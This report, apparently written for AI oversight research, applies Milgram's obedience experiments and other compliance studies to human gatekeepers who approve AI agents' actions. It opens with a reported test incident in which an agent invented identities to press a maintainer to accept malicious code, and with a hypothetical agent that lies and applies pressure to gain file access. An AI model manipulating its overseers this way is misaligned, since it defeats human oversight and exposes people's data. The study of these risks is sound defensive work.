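# What compliance research predicts about human overseers facing manipulative AI

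## The question and the terms it needs

Some AI systems can take certain actions only after a person approves. Suppose an employee is building a website with a coding agent, an AI model that can write files and run commands. The agent can already read and change files in the project folder. Partway through, it asks for access to the employee's whole home directory, which also holds saved passwords, a few contracts and a spreadsheet of colleagues' salaries. It says one of the site's templates seems to be outside the project folder, and when the employee hesitates, it gives another reason. No filter, manager or second reviewer will check the request, so the agent gets access to all these files if the employee clicks "allow".

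An approval step like this protects the files only if the employee can resist pressure from whoever wants the approval. So it matters how often people in that position go along with requests they should refuse, and what makes them more or less likely to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI risks, lists manipulation as one way an AI system might one day evade oversight.

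*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes something close to this in July 2026. The institute had set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and deliberately given them open access to the internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, whose human maintainers must approve any change. It researched the maintainers, made up several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test, and a single case can't show how often this happens. Still, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it did so while trying to finish its task.

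### Overseers, compliance and manipulation

An *overseer* is a person charged with checking what an AI system does and able to stop it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) has a similar definition, describing people who reduce the risks of an AI system, usually while it runs, alone or in a team. It distinguishes them from users, who only operate the system, though the employee with the website is both. A *gatekeeper* is an overseer whose approval a particular action requires. Someone who reads the logs each evening and can shut the system down is an overseer but not a gatekeeper. An agent trying to take a particular action has more to gain from persuading a gatekeeper than another overseer, because it needs the gatekeeper's approval to proceed.

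*Compliance* means doing what another party asks, whatever the reason. The word doesn't imply wrongdoing, so a nurse who gives the right drug at the right dose when asked has also complied. *Obedience* is compliance with someone the person regards as having authority. Psychologists often define it more narrowly. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023) require a legitimate authority, a demand that the person finds immoral, a felt conflict over it, and an outcome in the authority's favour. By their definition, someone who carries out an order they see nothing wrong with has not obeyed. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what looked like electric shocks. Participants counted as obedient only if they went on to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

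A coding agent has no rank over the employee overseeing it, so the broader term, "compliance", usually fits better than "obedience". "Obedience" applies when the agent invokes somebody who does have rank ("your manager has already signed this off"), or when the employee has come to treat the agent itself as a technical authority.

The terms for the requester's side are messier. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines *persuasion* as any influence on a belief or action that the target could in theory resist, which excludes coercion, such as a threat of violence. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and *manipulation*, which misrepresents facts or exploits biases and mental shortcuts in ways likely to damage the person's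 ability to decide. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead defines manipulation as influence that works without the target's full awareness or understanding. The two definitions differ on flattery that the target has noticed, which still exploits a bias but is hardly secret. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues is easier to apply to approvals, because an investigator can start from the messages without first establishing what the employee noticed.

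The agent might tell the employee, "The template is in another folder," which is rational persuasion if it is true and relevant to the request. "IT has cleared this for everyone" is deception if IT has not. "You're the only one on the team who hasn't allowed this, and the launch is tomorrow" could be entirely true and still work by embarrassing and rushing the employee. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice because one conversation can contain both kinds of persuasion. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

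Sound reasons can also lead to a bad approval. In another of their examples, someone persuades a person to give a child a nutritious meal, and the person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. An employee who has forgotten about the salary spreadsheet is in a similar position. The agent doesn't need to lie or apply pressure. It can give honest reasons for wanting the directory without reminding the employee about the spreadsheet.

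It helps to distinguish the method of influence from its result. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measure both how often a model uses manipulative cues and how far people's beliefs or behaviour change after talking to it. They call the second measure *persuasive* efficacy, because a person who changed their mind may have been responding to a good argument. Compliance studies mostly record the result, by counting who complied, and leave the reasons open to debate.

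### Who stands where

Using those studies as evidence about AI requires matching the roles. The model corresponds to the experimenter, the doctor or the caller, and the overseer corresponds to the participant, the nurse or the employee. Whoever would be harmed corresponds to the patient or the learner (Milgram's name for the person who seemed to receive the shocks).

| | Milgram's experiments | Unsafe orders to nurses | Social-engineering tests | Approval of an AI's actions |
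|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Experimenter | Doctor | Caller with a false story | The model, or a person relaying its case |
| Who decides | Participant, as "teacher" | Nurse | Employee | Overseer |
| Who bears the harm | "Learner" | Patient | The employer and its customers | Anyone the action would injure |

A *social-engineering test* is an authorised test of whether staff will give access or information to someone with a false story.

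The last column includes a relaying person because a model can try to persuade the gatekeeper through someone else. It can convince a colleague, who then asks the gatekeeper in good faith, or it can invent a colleague, as the agent did in the incident AISI reported. The comparison is loose in places (an experimenter in the room is a different presence from text in a window), and how much that matters depends on which finding one wants to apply.

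### Why look to compliance studies

In compliance studies, researchers pressured people to do something they should have refused and recorded whether they did it. A security team learns much less from a survey that asks staff whether they would hand over a password. The cases worth examining are Milgram's experiments and their successors, studies in which doctors gave nurses unsafe orders, social-engineering tests of employees, and recent experiments in which language models steered people's decisions.

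This report draws on compliance research because there isn't yet a good body of direct tests on people whose job is to oversee AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that empirical research has only begun to look at how people oversee AI in real settings. Most of the earlier work it found was either conceptual or confined to artificial checking tasks. The paper itself is based on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from the company that employs the researchers. Such interviews can show how developers think about checking an agent's work, but not how often they give in to it.

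Existing experiments address the problem indirectly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan compared designs for permission systems, and the prompts described each action without recommending approval.

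*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the AI developer Anthropic, describes the largest of these tests, a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a request to run a plainly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. This is close to a direct test of gatekeepers, but it tests their attention, since no one argued with them or gave them a reason to approve the command. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product change that replaced most such prompts with an automated check.

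None of these studies includes a model that tries to persuade the person. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) did include one, and one of its four scenarios was a request for the home directory, but its 120 participants were online recruits, not working overseers. Akbulut and colleagues tested persuasion on 10,101 participants, but the topics were public policy, finance and health, and no participant was guarding anything for an employer. Until someone tests working overseers against a persuasive model, the older studies are only indirect evidence, and a reader has to judge in each case whether the findings apply.

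### Reading a rate from a small sample

Researchers usually run this kind of experiment in several versions, called *conditions*, each with its own participants. The *compliance rate* is the percentage of people in a condition who did what the requester asked. It doesn't show how many people were in the condition, and that number can be small.

Say that 4 of 20 people comply. The rate is 20%. Another twenty people from the same population might easily have produced two compliers, or six, so 20% is only an estimate of the rate one would find by testing everybody. A *95% confidence interval* puts a range around the estimate. One standard way to compute it looks for two limits:

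- The lower limit is the true rate at which four *or more* of twenty people would comply only 2.5% of the time. That is 5.7%.
- The upper limit is the true rate at which four *or fewer* would comply only 2.5% of the time. That is 43.7%.

The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 6% to 44%. A 20% compliance rate in this sample fits a true rate of one person in fifteen, and also one of two in five. Over many studies, intervals built this way would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. A 90% interval is narrower, and NIST, the US standards institute, calculates it as about 7% to 40% for the same case. Other formulas give slightly different limits. The Wilson method, which Wachowiak and colleagues use, gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 42% for 4 of 20.

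Larger samples narrow the range. Anthropic reports that 143 of its 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. A condition in which none of 20 people complied doesn't prove safety, because its interval still reaches up to 17%.

An interval reflects only sampling error. It doesn't account for whether the participants believed in the situation, or whether paid testers behave like staff whose own files are at stake, so even a very precise figure can describe the wrong people.

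Comparisons between conditions need even more care, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose 10 of 20 people (50%) comply when the requester stays in the room, and 4 of 20 (20%) comply when the requester leaves. Even if leaving made no difference, chance would produce a gap this wide or wider about one time in ten.

Some studies report such comparisons as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. In the first of these invented conditions, ten people complied and ten refused, so the odds of compliance are 10/10, or 1. In the second, four complied and sixteen refused, so the odds are 4/16, or 0.25. The odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second, 1/0.25, or 4. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both conditions.

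The rates are 50% and 20%, so people in the first condition were 2.5 times as likely to comply. This figure is the *risk ratio*, and the odds ratio of 4 does not mean "four times as likely to comply". The two ratios are close when the event is rare, and *Measures of frequency and effect in clinical research* gives under 10% as the rule of thumb. They differ more for common events, and compliance is often common. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives an example from a malaria trial, in which 73.8% of people with a fever got tested when a subsidy made the test cheaper, against 51% without the subsidy. The risk ratio is 1.45 and the odds ratio is 2.7.

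Odds ratios also have confidence intervals, which are very wide in small samples. For the invented example, a common approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.98 to about 16, so the data are compatible with no difference (an odds ratio of 1) and with a very large one. Published odds ratios often come from a statistical model that adjusts for other factors, such as which scenario a participant faced. A reader who calculates the ratio from the raw counts will then get a different number, though neither is wrong.

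## What raised and lowered obedience in Milgram's experiments

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran 23 versions of one experiment. In the 21 versions that are comparable, the share of participants who obeyed the experimenter to the end ranged from 2.5% to 92.5%. Most accounts give only one rate, about 65%. Yale students who had only read a description of the experiment expected about 1%. The differences between the versions matter more here than the 65% figure, because an organisation that has people approving an AI's actions can change their situation more easily than their character.

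### One session, step by step

Milgram recruited men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven for what he called a study of memory and learning. Each man got $4.50 for coming and could keep it whatever happened. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, describes the routine:

1. The participant meets an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered man of 47 who seems to be another volunteer. This man is an accountant whom Milgram has trained for the part.
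2. The two draw slips of paper for the roles of teacher and learner. Both slips say "Teacher", so the participant always gets that role.
3. The experimenter straps the learner into a chair in the next room and attaches an electrode to his wrist. He says that the shocks can be extremely painful but do no permanent damage.
4. The participant sits down at a shock generator with 30 switches, which run from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels start at "Slight Shock" and go up to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches say only "XXX". He takes a real 45-volt shock as a sample. The learner never receives any.
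5. The participant reads out word pairs and then tests the learner on them. For each wrong answer he announces the voltage, presses the switch and moves one switch up. The learner gives about three wrong answers for every right one, so the voltage climbs quickly.

The learner's protests follow a script too. *'The last possible resort'* (Gibson, 2013) describes the script for the *voice-feedback* condition, the usual baseline. In this condition, the participant hears the learner from the next room. The learner grunts at 75 volts. At 150 he demands to be let out, and at 180 he cries that he can't stand the pain. By 270 volts he is screaming, at 300 he refuses to answer any more questions, and after 330 he falls silent. The experimenter tells the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

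Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter used a *prod*, a scripted sentence urging him to continue. He started with "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that failed he said, "The experiment requires that you continue," and after that, "It is absolutely essential that you continue." The fourth and last prod was "You have no other choice, you must go on." He had separate answers ready for anyone who asked about injury or pointed out that the learner wanted to stop. If the participant still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. If he gave in, the experimenter went back to the first prod the next time he balked. (At least, that was the plan. Gibson found on the tapes that the experimenter did not always keep to it.)

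Milgram scored each person by the highest switch he pressed, from 0 to 30, and called anyone who stopped before the thirtieth "defiant". Sorting people into obedient and defiant leaves out how far they went before stopping and whether they objected. A man who stopped at 435 volts counts as defiant, while a man who objected at every switch but pressed them all counts as obedient, like those who never objected. Many of the obedient did object. Visible distress was also a poor sign that someone was about to refuse. Milgram saw participants sweat, tremble, stutter and dig their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 men in his first condition had fits of nervous laughter.

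### How the rate moved

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists every condition in the order Milgram ran it, based on his handwritten data sheets in the Yale archive. The table below uses its numbers, and the last column is a 95% interval calculated by the exact method. Milgram's 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, covers only 18 conditions and numbers them differently.

| No. | What was different | Reached 450 volts | Rate | 95% interval |
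|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Voice feedback (baseline) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 46–77% |
| 3 | Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% | 25–57% |
| 4 | Participant holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% | 17–47% |
| 7 | Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% | 3–24% |
| 13 | Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% | 80–98% |
| 14 | Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 0–13% |
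| 15 | Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6–44% |
| 18 | Experimenter leaves, reachable by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% | 11–38% |
| 19 | Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | 23–54% |
| 23 | Office in Bridgeport, no link to Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 32–64% |
| 24 | Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% | 3–38% |

The familiar 65% obedience rate is 26 of 40 participants. Milgram found this rate in both condition 1, where the learner only pounded on the wall, and condition 5, where he mentioned heart trouble.

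In condition 14, a control, the experimenter told participants that they could use any shock level they liked, and 38 of the 40 never went past 150 volts. So the men who went to 450 volts in the baseline did it, on the whole, because someone kept telling them to, not because they wanted to hurt somebody and had found an excuse. The one man who reached 450 volts in condition 14 wasn't obeying anyone, since nobody had ordered him to raise the level.

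Obedience fell as the learner was brought closer, from 65% when participants could only hear him pounding on the wall to 30% when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. The overall trend is convincing, but the differences between adjacent conditions are less so. For example, four more people obeyed in the same-room condition than in the touch condition, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in three.

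In condition 13 the participant read out the word pairs while an accomplice of Milgram's, posing as another volunteer, worked the switches. All but three participants continued to the end. Like a gatekeeper who clicks "allow" but doesn't run the command, the participant didn't give the shocks himself. But nobody asked him to authorise them, as a gatekeeper would be asked to, and he only did a side task and let them happen.

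Condition 7 also used accomplices posing as fellow teachers. The two accomplices defied the experimenter, who then urged the participant to continue without them, but 36 of 40 participants refused too. Peer pressure to obey had a much smaller effect. In condition 9, two accomplices pressed the participant to obey, and 29 of 40 did (72.5%), ten percentage points above the baseline. The effects differ partly because the baseline rate of 62.5% had more room to fall than to rise. Milgram always used two dissenters in condition 7, and in Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication, a single dissenter made little difference.

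When the experimenter left the room, obedience fell to 9 of 40 participants in one condition and 15 of 40 in the other. Some participants avoided openly refusing. They kept pressing the lowest switch but told the experimenter by telephone that they were raising the shock level, so anyone relying on their reports would have thought they were complying.

Sources differ on how many participants obeyed fully when one experimenter called for a stop at 150 volts and the other insisted on going on. *Meta-Milgram* reports that 4 of 20 went to 450 volts, using only the second part of the condition because the first ended at 150 volts. *Culture of Shock*, a Scientific American overview by the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*), lists the same condition as one in which nobody went to 450 volts. On either count, the disagreement stopped most participants.

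### One regression for 21 conditions

Conditions of 20 or 40 people are too small to compare reliably in pairs, and Milgram often changed several things at once. Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled the conditions, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts would have meant *defying* the experimenter. Of the 740 people in the remaining 21 conditions, 323 (43.6%) obeyed.

*Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, in The Conversation, correctly stresses that a majority of Milgram's participants disobeyed. This is a useful corrective to the 65% figure, but the overall obedience rate of 43.6% is no more the natural rate of human obedience than 65% is. It is an average over the conditions Milgram happened to run, and it would be lower if he had run three more with dissenting peers.

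The variation is more informative. The researchers coded each condition on 14 features, such as whether the experimenter was in the room, and fitted a logistic regression. For each feature, this method estimates a coefficient, B, while holding the other features constant. If the feature is present, the odds of obedience are multiplied by e^B, where e is about 2.718. A coefficient of zero means no change, a negative one means lower odds and a positive one means higher odds. Eight features had a statistically significant effect:

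| Feature | B | Odds multiplied by | Conditions with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody directs the participant to raise the level | −2.79 | 0.06 | 11, 14, 22 |
| Fellow teachers refuse | −2.49 | 0.08 | 7 |
| Another person presses the switch | 2.22 | 9.2 | 13 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | −2.03 | 0.13 | 24 |
| Experimenters disagree | −2.01 | 0.13 | 15 |
| A peer takes over the experimenter's role | 1.37 | 3.9 | 17, 22 |
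| Experimenter leaves the room | −1.14 | 0.32 | 17, 18, 19, 22 |
| Learner is closer | −1.14 (trend) | see below | compared across 1–4 |

The coefficient for closeness describes a trend over four steps, so e^B has no simple meaning and the raw counts are easier to read. The odds of obedience fell by more than three quarters, from 26/14 with pounding on the wall to 12/28 with hand contact.

The participant's sex, the learner's heart trouble, and having two experimenters who agreed made no significant difference to obedience once the regression controlled for the other features. The effect of peer pressure to obey fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

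Features on the experimenter's side and features on the learner's side predicted obedience about equally well. Obedience fell when the experimenter exerted less pressure and when the learner was more present to the participant. Accounts that treat the experiments purely as a study of authority leave out the learner's influence.

### What the coefficient for dissenting peers can and cannot show

Take the 25 people who obeyed and the 15 who refused in the voice-feedback condition, and add two dissenting peers:

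- The odds of obedience without dissenters are 25/15, or 1.67.
- The coefficient is −2.49, and e^−2.49 is 0.083.
- The odds with dissenters are 1.67 × 0.083, or 0.138.
- Odds of 0.138 correspond to a rate of 0.138/1.138, or about 12%.

The model matches the 10% obedience Milgram observed in condition 7 (4 of 40 participants) because its coefficient for dissenting peers was fitted to that result, so the match is not a successful prediction. No other condition had dissenting peers, so no other data constrain the coefficient. If 20 of the 40 had obeyed, fitting would have produced a different coefficient that matched that result equally well.

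The calculation gives 12% rather than 10% because it started from the observed 62.5%, so even this small gap has nothing to do with peers. The regression's own estimate of the baseline, worked out from the published coefficients, is about 57%, and the same multiplication starting from that figure gives exactly 10%.

An independent test would need people whose behaviour had not gone into the estimate, either a new group with two dissenters or, better, dissenters in a different task. Without such a test, the only evidence is the comparison between 4 of 40 and 25 of 40. That difference is far larger than chance would produce, and the regression adds little to it.

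The same goes for three other features in the table: disagreeing experimenters, another person at the switch, and a friend or relative as learner. Each appears in only one condition, so the regression can't separate its effect from that of anything else unique to that condition.

When the learner was a friend or relative of the teacher, much else about the experiment also changed. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition* (Russell, 2014) reconstructs this condition from Milgram's papers. Participants brought someone they had known for at least two years, and the two drew lots for the roles of teacher and learner. Once the experimenter and the teacher had left the room, Milgram came out of hiding, unstrapped the learner and coached him in how to yell. The learners were therefore amateurs whose protests varied, and they often called the teacher by name.

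According to Russell, Milgram ran this condition while he was working in Bridgeport, although Haslam and colleagues coded it as a Yale condition. The location can't explain the whole effect, since 19 of 40 people obeyed in the other Bridgeport condition and only 3 of 20 in this one. But it may explain part of it, so the evidence doesn't justify attributing the full −2.03 to intimacy.

Four in five participants in this condition stopped before the 195-volt switch. One, a father whose son was in the chair, politely tried to end the session after the 165-volt shock by offering to return both their payments. When the experimenter told him to go on, he lost his temper and refused. Milgram privately thought the condition was as powerful a demonstration of disobedience as anyone could find, but he never published a full account of it. Russell argues that this was because other psychologists were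 attacking the ethics of the experiments by 1964, and an account of people ordered to shock their friends would have helped the critics.

### Why the fit is limited

The regression has a Nagelkerke R² of 0.30. On this scale, 0 means the features don't help predict who obeys, and 1 means they perfectly predict what each person does. So the 14 features appear to leave out most of what mattered.

They missed very little of what differed *between* conditions. If one drops the features and simply gives each of the 21 conditions its own obedience rate, R² rises only to about 0.31. What remains is variation *within* conditions. In the voice-feedback condition, 25 men continued and 15 stopped, in the same room with the same script, and no description of the set-up can tell them apart. (They may have differed in how far they believed in the shocks, for one thing, and the regression has no measure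 of that.)

Someone designing an approval step can change the obedience rate a great deal by changing the situation. But the designer can't predict from the situation which employees will give in, because in most of Milgram's conditions a fair number of people obeyed and a fair number refused.

The regression's close match to the conditions is also less impressive than it seems. Two pairs of conditions have identical codes, so the 21 conditions amount to 19 distinguishable set-ups, and a regression with 17 adjustable numbers could hardly have fitted them badly. It is best read as a summary of what happened in these experiments, and is much weaker evidence of what effect each feature would have elsewhere.

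### Peers in charge, and the name of Yale

Surprisingly, one coefficient in the table implies that the odds of obedience were nearly four times as high, other things equal, when someone who seemed to be an ordinary volunteer took over the experimenter's role. Taken at face value, this result means that people obey illegitimate authorities more readily than legitimate ones.

The effect appears only after the regression adjusts for the other features, and Haslam and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable. In the raw data, 15 of 40 people (38%) obeyed in the two conditions with a peer in charge, compared with 44% in the other conditions, and chance could easily account for that difference.

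In conditions 18 and 19, the experimenter left the room and 24 of 80 people obeyed (30%), so the regression treats roughly 30% as normal when he is absent. In condition 17, he also left, but a peer chose the shock levels, and 11 of 20 people obeyed (55%). The regression attributes the higher obedience to "illegitimacy" because that is the only variable available to explain it. But condition 17 also had a person in the room giving orders, while conditions 18 and 19 did not, so the coefficient may well reflect the presence of somebody insistent, whatever that person's status. The experimenter had also given the peer the authority to choose the shock levels, so the peer was hardly an illegitimate authority.

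In condition 22, the other condition with a peer in charge, only 4 of 20 participants obeyed. The peer merely suggested shock levels, and the experimenter had left the choice to the participants. Haslam and colleagues think this freedom explains the low rate more than the peer's lack of rank does. Condition 14 supports their explanation, because almost nobody gave the highest shock when the choice was free. Textbooks nevertheless often cite condition 22 as proof that people ignore orders from someone without standing.

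The two conditions give some reason to doubt that an overseer is safe from pressure just because it comes from a source with no formal authority, as it would with most AI agents. They don't show that rank is irrelevant, because they had 20 people each and differed from each other in more than one respect.

To test the effect of prestige, Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a run-down office in Bridgeport, under the name of an invented firm called Research Associates of Bridgeport, and 47.5% obeyed. How far this fell below the Yale rate depends on which Yale condition is used for comparison. The closest match is condition 5, which used the same script with the learner's heart trouble, and 65% obeyed. Condition 6 repeated that script with different actors, and 50% obeyed. The pooled rate for the two Yale conditions is 57.5%, ten points above Bridgeport.

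The regression's coefficient for the low-status setting is −0.40, which multiplies the odds of obedience by 0.67 and is not statistically significant. The 95% interval for that odds ratio runs from about 0.31 to 1.44, so removing the Yale name may have made no difference or may have cut the odds by two-thirds. The Conversation article says that obedience was no higher in a more prestigious setting, but "not detectably higher" would be safer. Even in Bridgeport, where Milgram removed the link to the university, participants still thought they were taking part in scientific research, for a firm with an office and an experimenter.

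### Refusals at 150 volts

The results so far concern who reached the last switch. In *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Packer (2008) combined data from eight of the conditions to examine where the other participants stopped. In all eight, participants were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asks to be released.

Packer found no link between participants' refusals and the learner's escalating expressions of pain. If sympathy made people quit, one would expect refusals to cluster around 270 volts, where the screaming starts. Packer suggests that those who quit thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders.

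He also found that conditions with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts, and that no other voltage showed this pattern. Some such relation is unavoidable, because obedience is what remains after all the refusals, and refusals are most common at 150 volts. Still, Packer's result counts against the possibility that conditions such as the one with the learner in the same room lowered obedience by making people quit a little more often at every switch. The changes that reduced obedience seem to have done so largely by getting people to act on the learner's first demand to be released.

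Condition 1 offers a rough check on Packer's finding that a distinct event matters more than the voltage on the label. The learner never speaks, and he makes no sound until 300 volts, when he pounds on the wall and stops answering. Milgram reports that none of the 40 participants stopped before that. Five refused to go beyond 300 volts, four gave one more shock and then quit, and the remaining five refusals were spread between 330 and 375 volts. The refusals shifted to the point of the learner's first protest, which fits Packer's finding, though the pounding could as easily express pain as a demand to be let out.

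It is harder to establish whether participants were responding to the learner's *right* to stop. Before 150 volts he had grunted but not asked for anything, so his demand to stop may also have been the first time the participant had to choose between him and the experimenter. A participant who pressed the next switch had already decided that the learner's objection didn't count, and the later objections were mostly the same one repeated more loudly.

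In Milgram's condition 8, the learner says at the outset that he will take part only if he can leave when he wants. If the learner's right to leave is what counts, as Packer's explanation holds, obedience should drop when he has claimed that right explicitly. It dropped to 16 of 40 participants, compared with 25 of 40 in the baseline. The regression estimated that the proviso halved the odds of obedience, but the interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.2 to 1.2, so there may have been no effect. The direction of the result favours Packer's explanation, but 40 participants are too few to settle it.

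## Competing explanations of why Milgram's participants continued

Most participants in the baseline pressed the next switch after hearing the learner demand to be let out, and few of them stopped later. In condition 5, 33 of the 40 men went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) continued to the end, according to figures that Künstler (2024), in *Understanding the Actions of Milgram's Subjects*, takes from Burger.

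Psychologists still disagree about why Milgram's participants continued. They may have handed responsibility to the experimenter, believed in the research, dreaded refusing him to his face, or become committed one small step at a time. Each explanation suggests a different change to approval procedures.

### Handing over responsibility

Milgram's own explanation was that people function in one of two modes. Normally they direct their behaviour and feel responsible for it. Under an authority they can enter an *agentic state*, in which they see themselves as carrying out somebody else's wishes and hold that person responsible. Someone in this state could feel terrible about giving the shocks and still continue.

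The best evidence for this explanation comes from experiments with real shocks. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) reports that people who gave another volunteer mildly painful shocks under orders felt less agency, responsibility and guilt, and less empathy for the victim's pain, than people who could choose.

Milgram's participants are harder for the theory to explain. After the session, he asked them to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the learner, the experimenter and themselves. Those who had refused took most of it on themselves, as the theory predicts, but those who had obeyed gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, reply that these answers were hindsight. Participants may well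 have blamed themselves once they saw what they had been capable of, whatever they felt while pressing the switches.

Götz and colleagues measured these feelings sooner, in an experiment where people put live beetles into what they thought was a working grinder. A hidden compartment kept the beetles safe. Those who complied reported more agency and responsibility after the beetles than after destroying other objects. This does not necessarily contradict Caspar's result, because Caspar compared ordered acts with free ones, while Götz and colleagues compared a distressing act with harmless ones. A person could feel more responsible for grinding a beetle than a coffee bean, and still feel less responsible for either when following instructions.

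Grzyb and Dolinski also tried to raise the participant's sense of responsibility directly. They argue that Milgram's "teacher" was really an examiner, since he never taught the learner anything. In their version, which stopped at 150 volts, half of the 80 participants first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner the material. Nine of these 40 refused to finish, compared with four of the 40 who only examined him. That difference could be chance (odds ratio 2.61, 95% interval 0.73 to 9.32), and their own Bayesian analysis of who finished favoured "no difference" by about seven to one. The teachers did need more prodding, and that difference was statistically significant. Grzyb and Dolinski write that the teaching "tremendously influenced" what people did, which is a much stronger claim than their data support.

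### Believing in the research

Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Megan Birney argue that participants continued because they identified with the scientific purpose and with the experimenter as its representative. Participants heard both the experimenter and the learner, and on this account, called *engaged followership*, those who identified more with the learner stopped. The three researchers reject the view that those who continued had stopped thinking about right and wrong.

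This explanation fits the differences in obedience between conditions well. Reicher, Haslam and a colleague gave people descriptions of Milgram's conditions and asked how far each would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in conditions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter, and lower where they expected more with the learner. But the raters were guessing about people in a laboratory fifty years earlier, and their ratings may reflect how easy it seemed to refuse in each condition rather than identification.

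In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged five of Milgram's conditions with 14 professional actors. Each actor played a character they had developed, without knowing in advance what the study involved. The actors stopped at about the same levels as Milgram's participants, and those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner went further. But there were fewer than three actors per condition on average, and they were deciding what a character would do.

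Caspar objects that if people obeyed in order to help science, they should have obeyed equally in every condition, and they didn't. But the theory also holds that obedience depends on whom the participant identifies with, and this changes when the learner is brought closer or the experimenter leaves the room. The participants' distress is not a strong objection either, since a person can believe in a project and hate what it requires.

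Other evidence is more damaging to the theory. Götz and colleagues cite an analysis of Milgram's archive in which few obedient participants gave identification with science as their reason for continuing. In a 2025 experiment, *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb and colleagues presented the memory test as purely commercial marketing research. Grzyb and Dolinski report that obedience was just as high as when participants believed the purpose was scientific. The theory could still hold if people identify with whatever project they have joined, but then it is no longer about science. Finding no difference is also weak evidence if nearly everyone complies under both descriptions, and in the standard version of Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment, 90% went to the last switch used.

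Recordings of the sessions also cast doubt on the idea that participants continued because they cared about the memory study. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, describes an analysis by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy of 136 sessions from four conditions. For each shock, the participant was supposed to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. Nobody who obeyed to the end followed this procedure throughout. Obedient participants broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't have heard it, which undermined the memory test.

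Participants who eventually refused broke the procedure in only 30.6% of the sequences they completed. Kaposi and Sumeghy treat this gap as further evidence against willing obedience, but the comparison is not quite fair, because violations were rare early in a session and common once the protests grew louder, and most of those who refused had left by then. Stress could also explain the violations, since frightened people skip steps even in a task they believe in.

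### Not wanting to refuse to his face

Milgram noticed that participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they stopped. In 2024, Nestar Russell and Raphaël Künstler made this dread the centre of a different explanation. In their account, the participant wants to stop, but doing so means telling the experimenter, who is in the same room, that what he is doing is wrong.

The most persuasive evidence that participants continued because they found it hard to confront the experimenter comes from Milgram's telephone condition, where some secretly kept to the lowest shock. They had decided to spare the learner and preferred lying to the experimenter over arguing with him. They were plainly not obeying mindlessly, and they were not serving the research, since they were corrupting its data.

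Künstler also compared groups of conditions. On average, 11.25% of participants went to the end in conditions where they could stop without clashing with the experimenter, compared with 54.61% where stopping required a clash. The difference is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the need for a clash caused it.

Grzyb and Dolinski, who report these averages, don't list the conditions behind them, and Milgram's results produce 11.25% in more than one way:

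- The condition in which participants chose the shock level freely (2.5%) and the one in which a peer, not the experimenter, called for higher shocks (20%) average exactly 11.25%.
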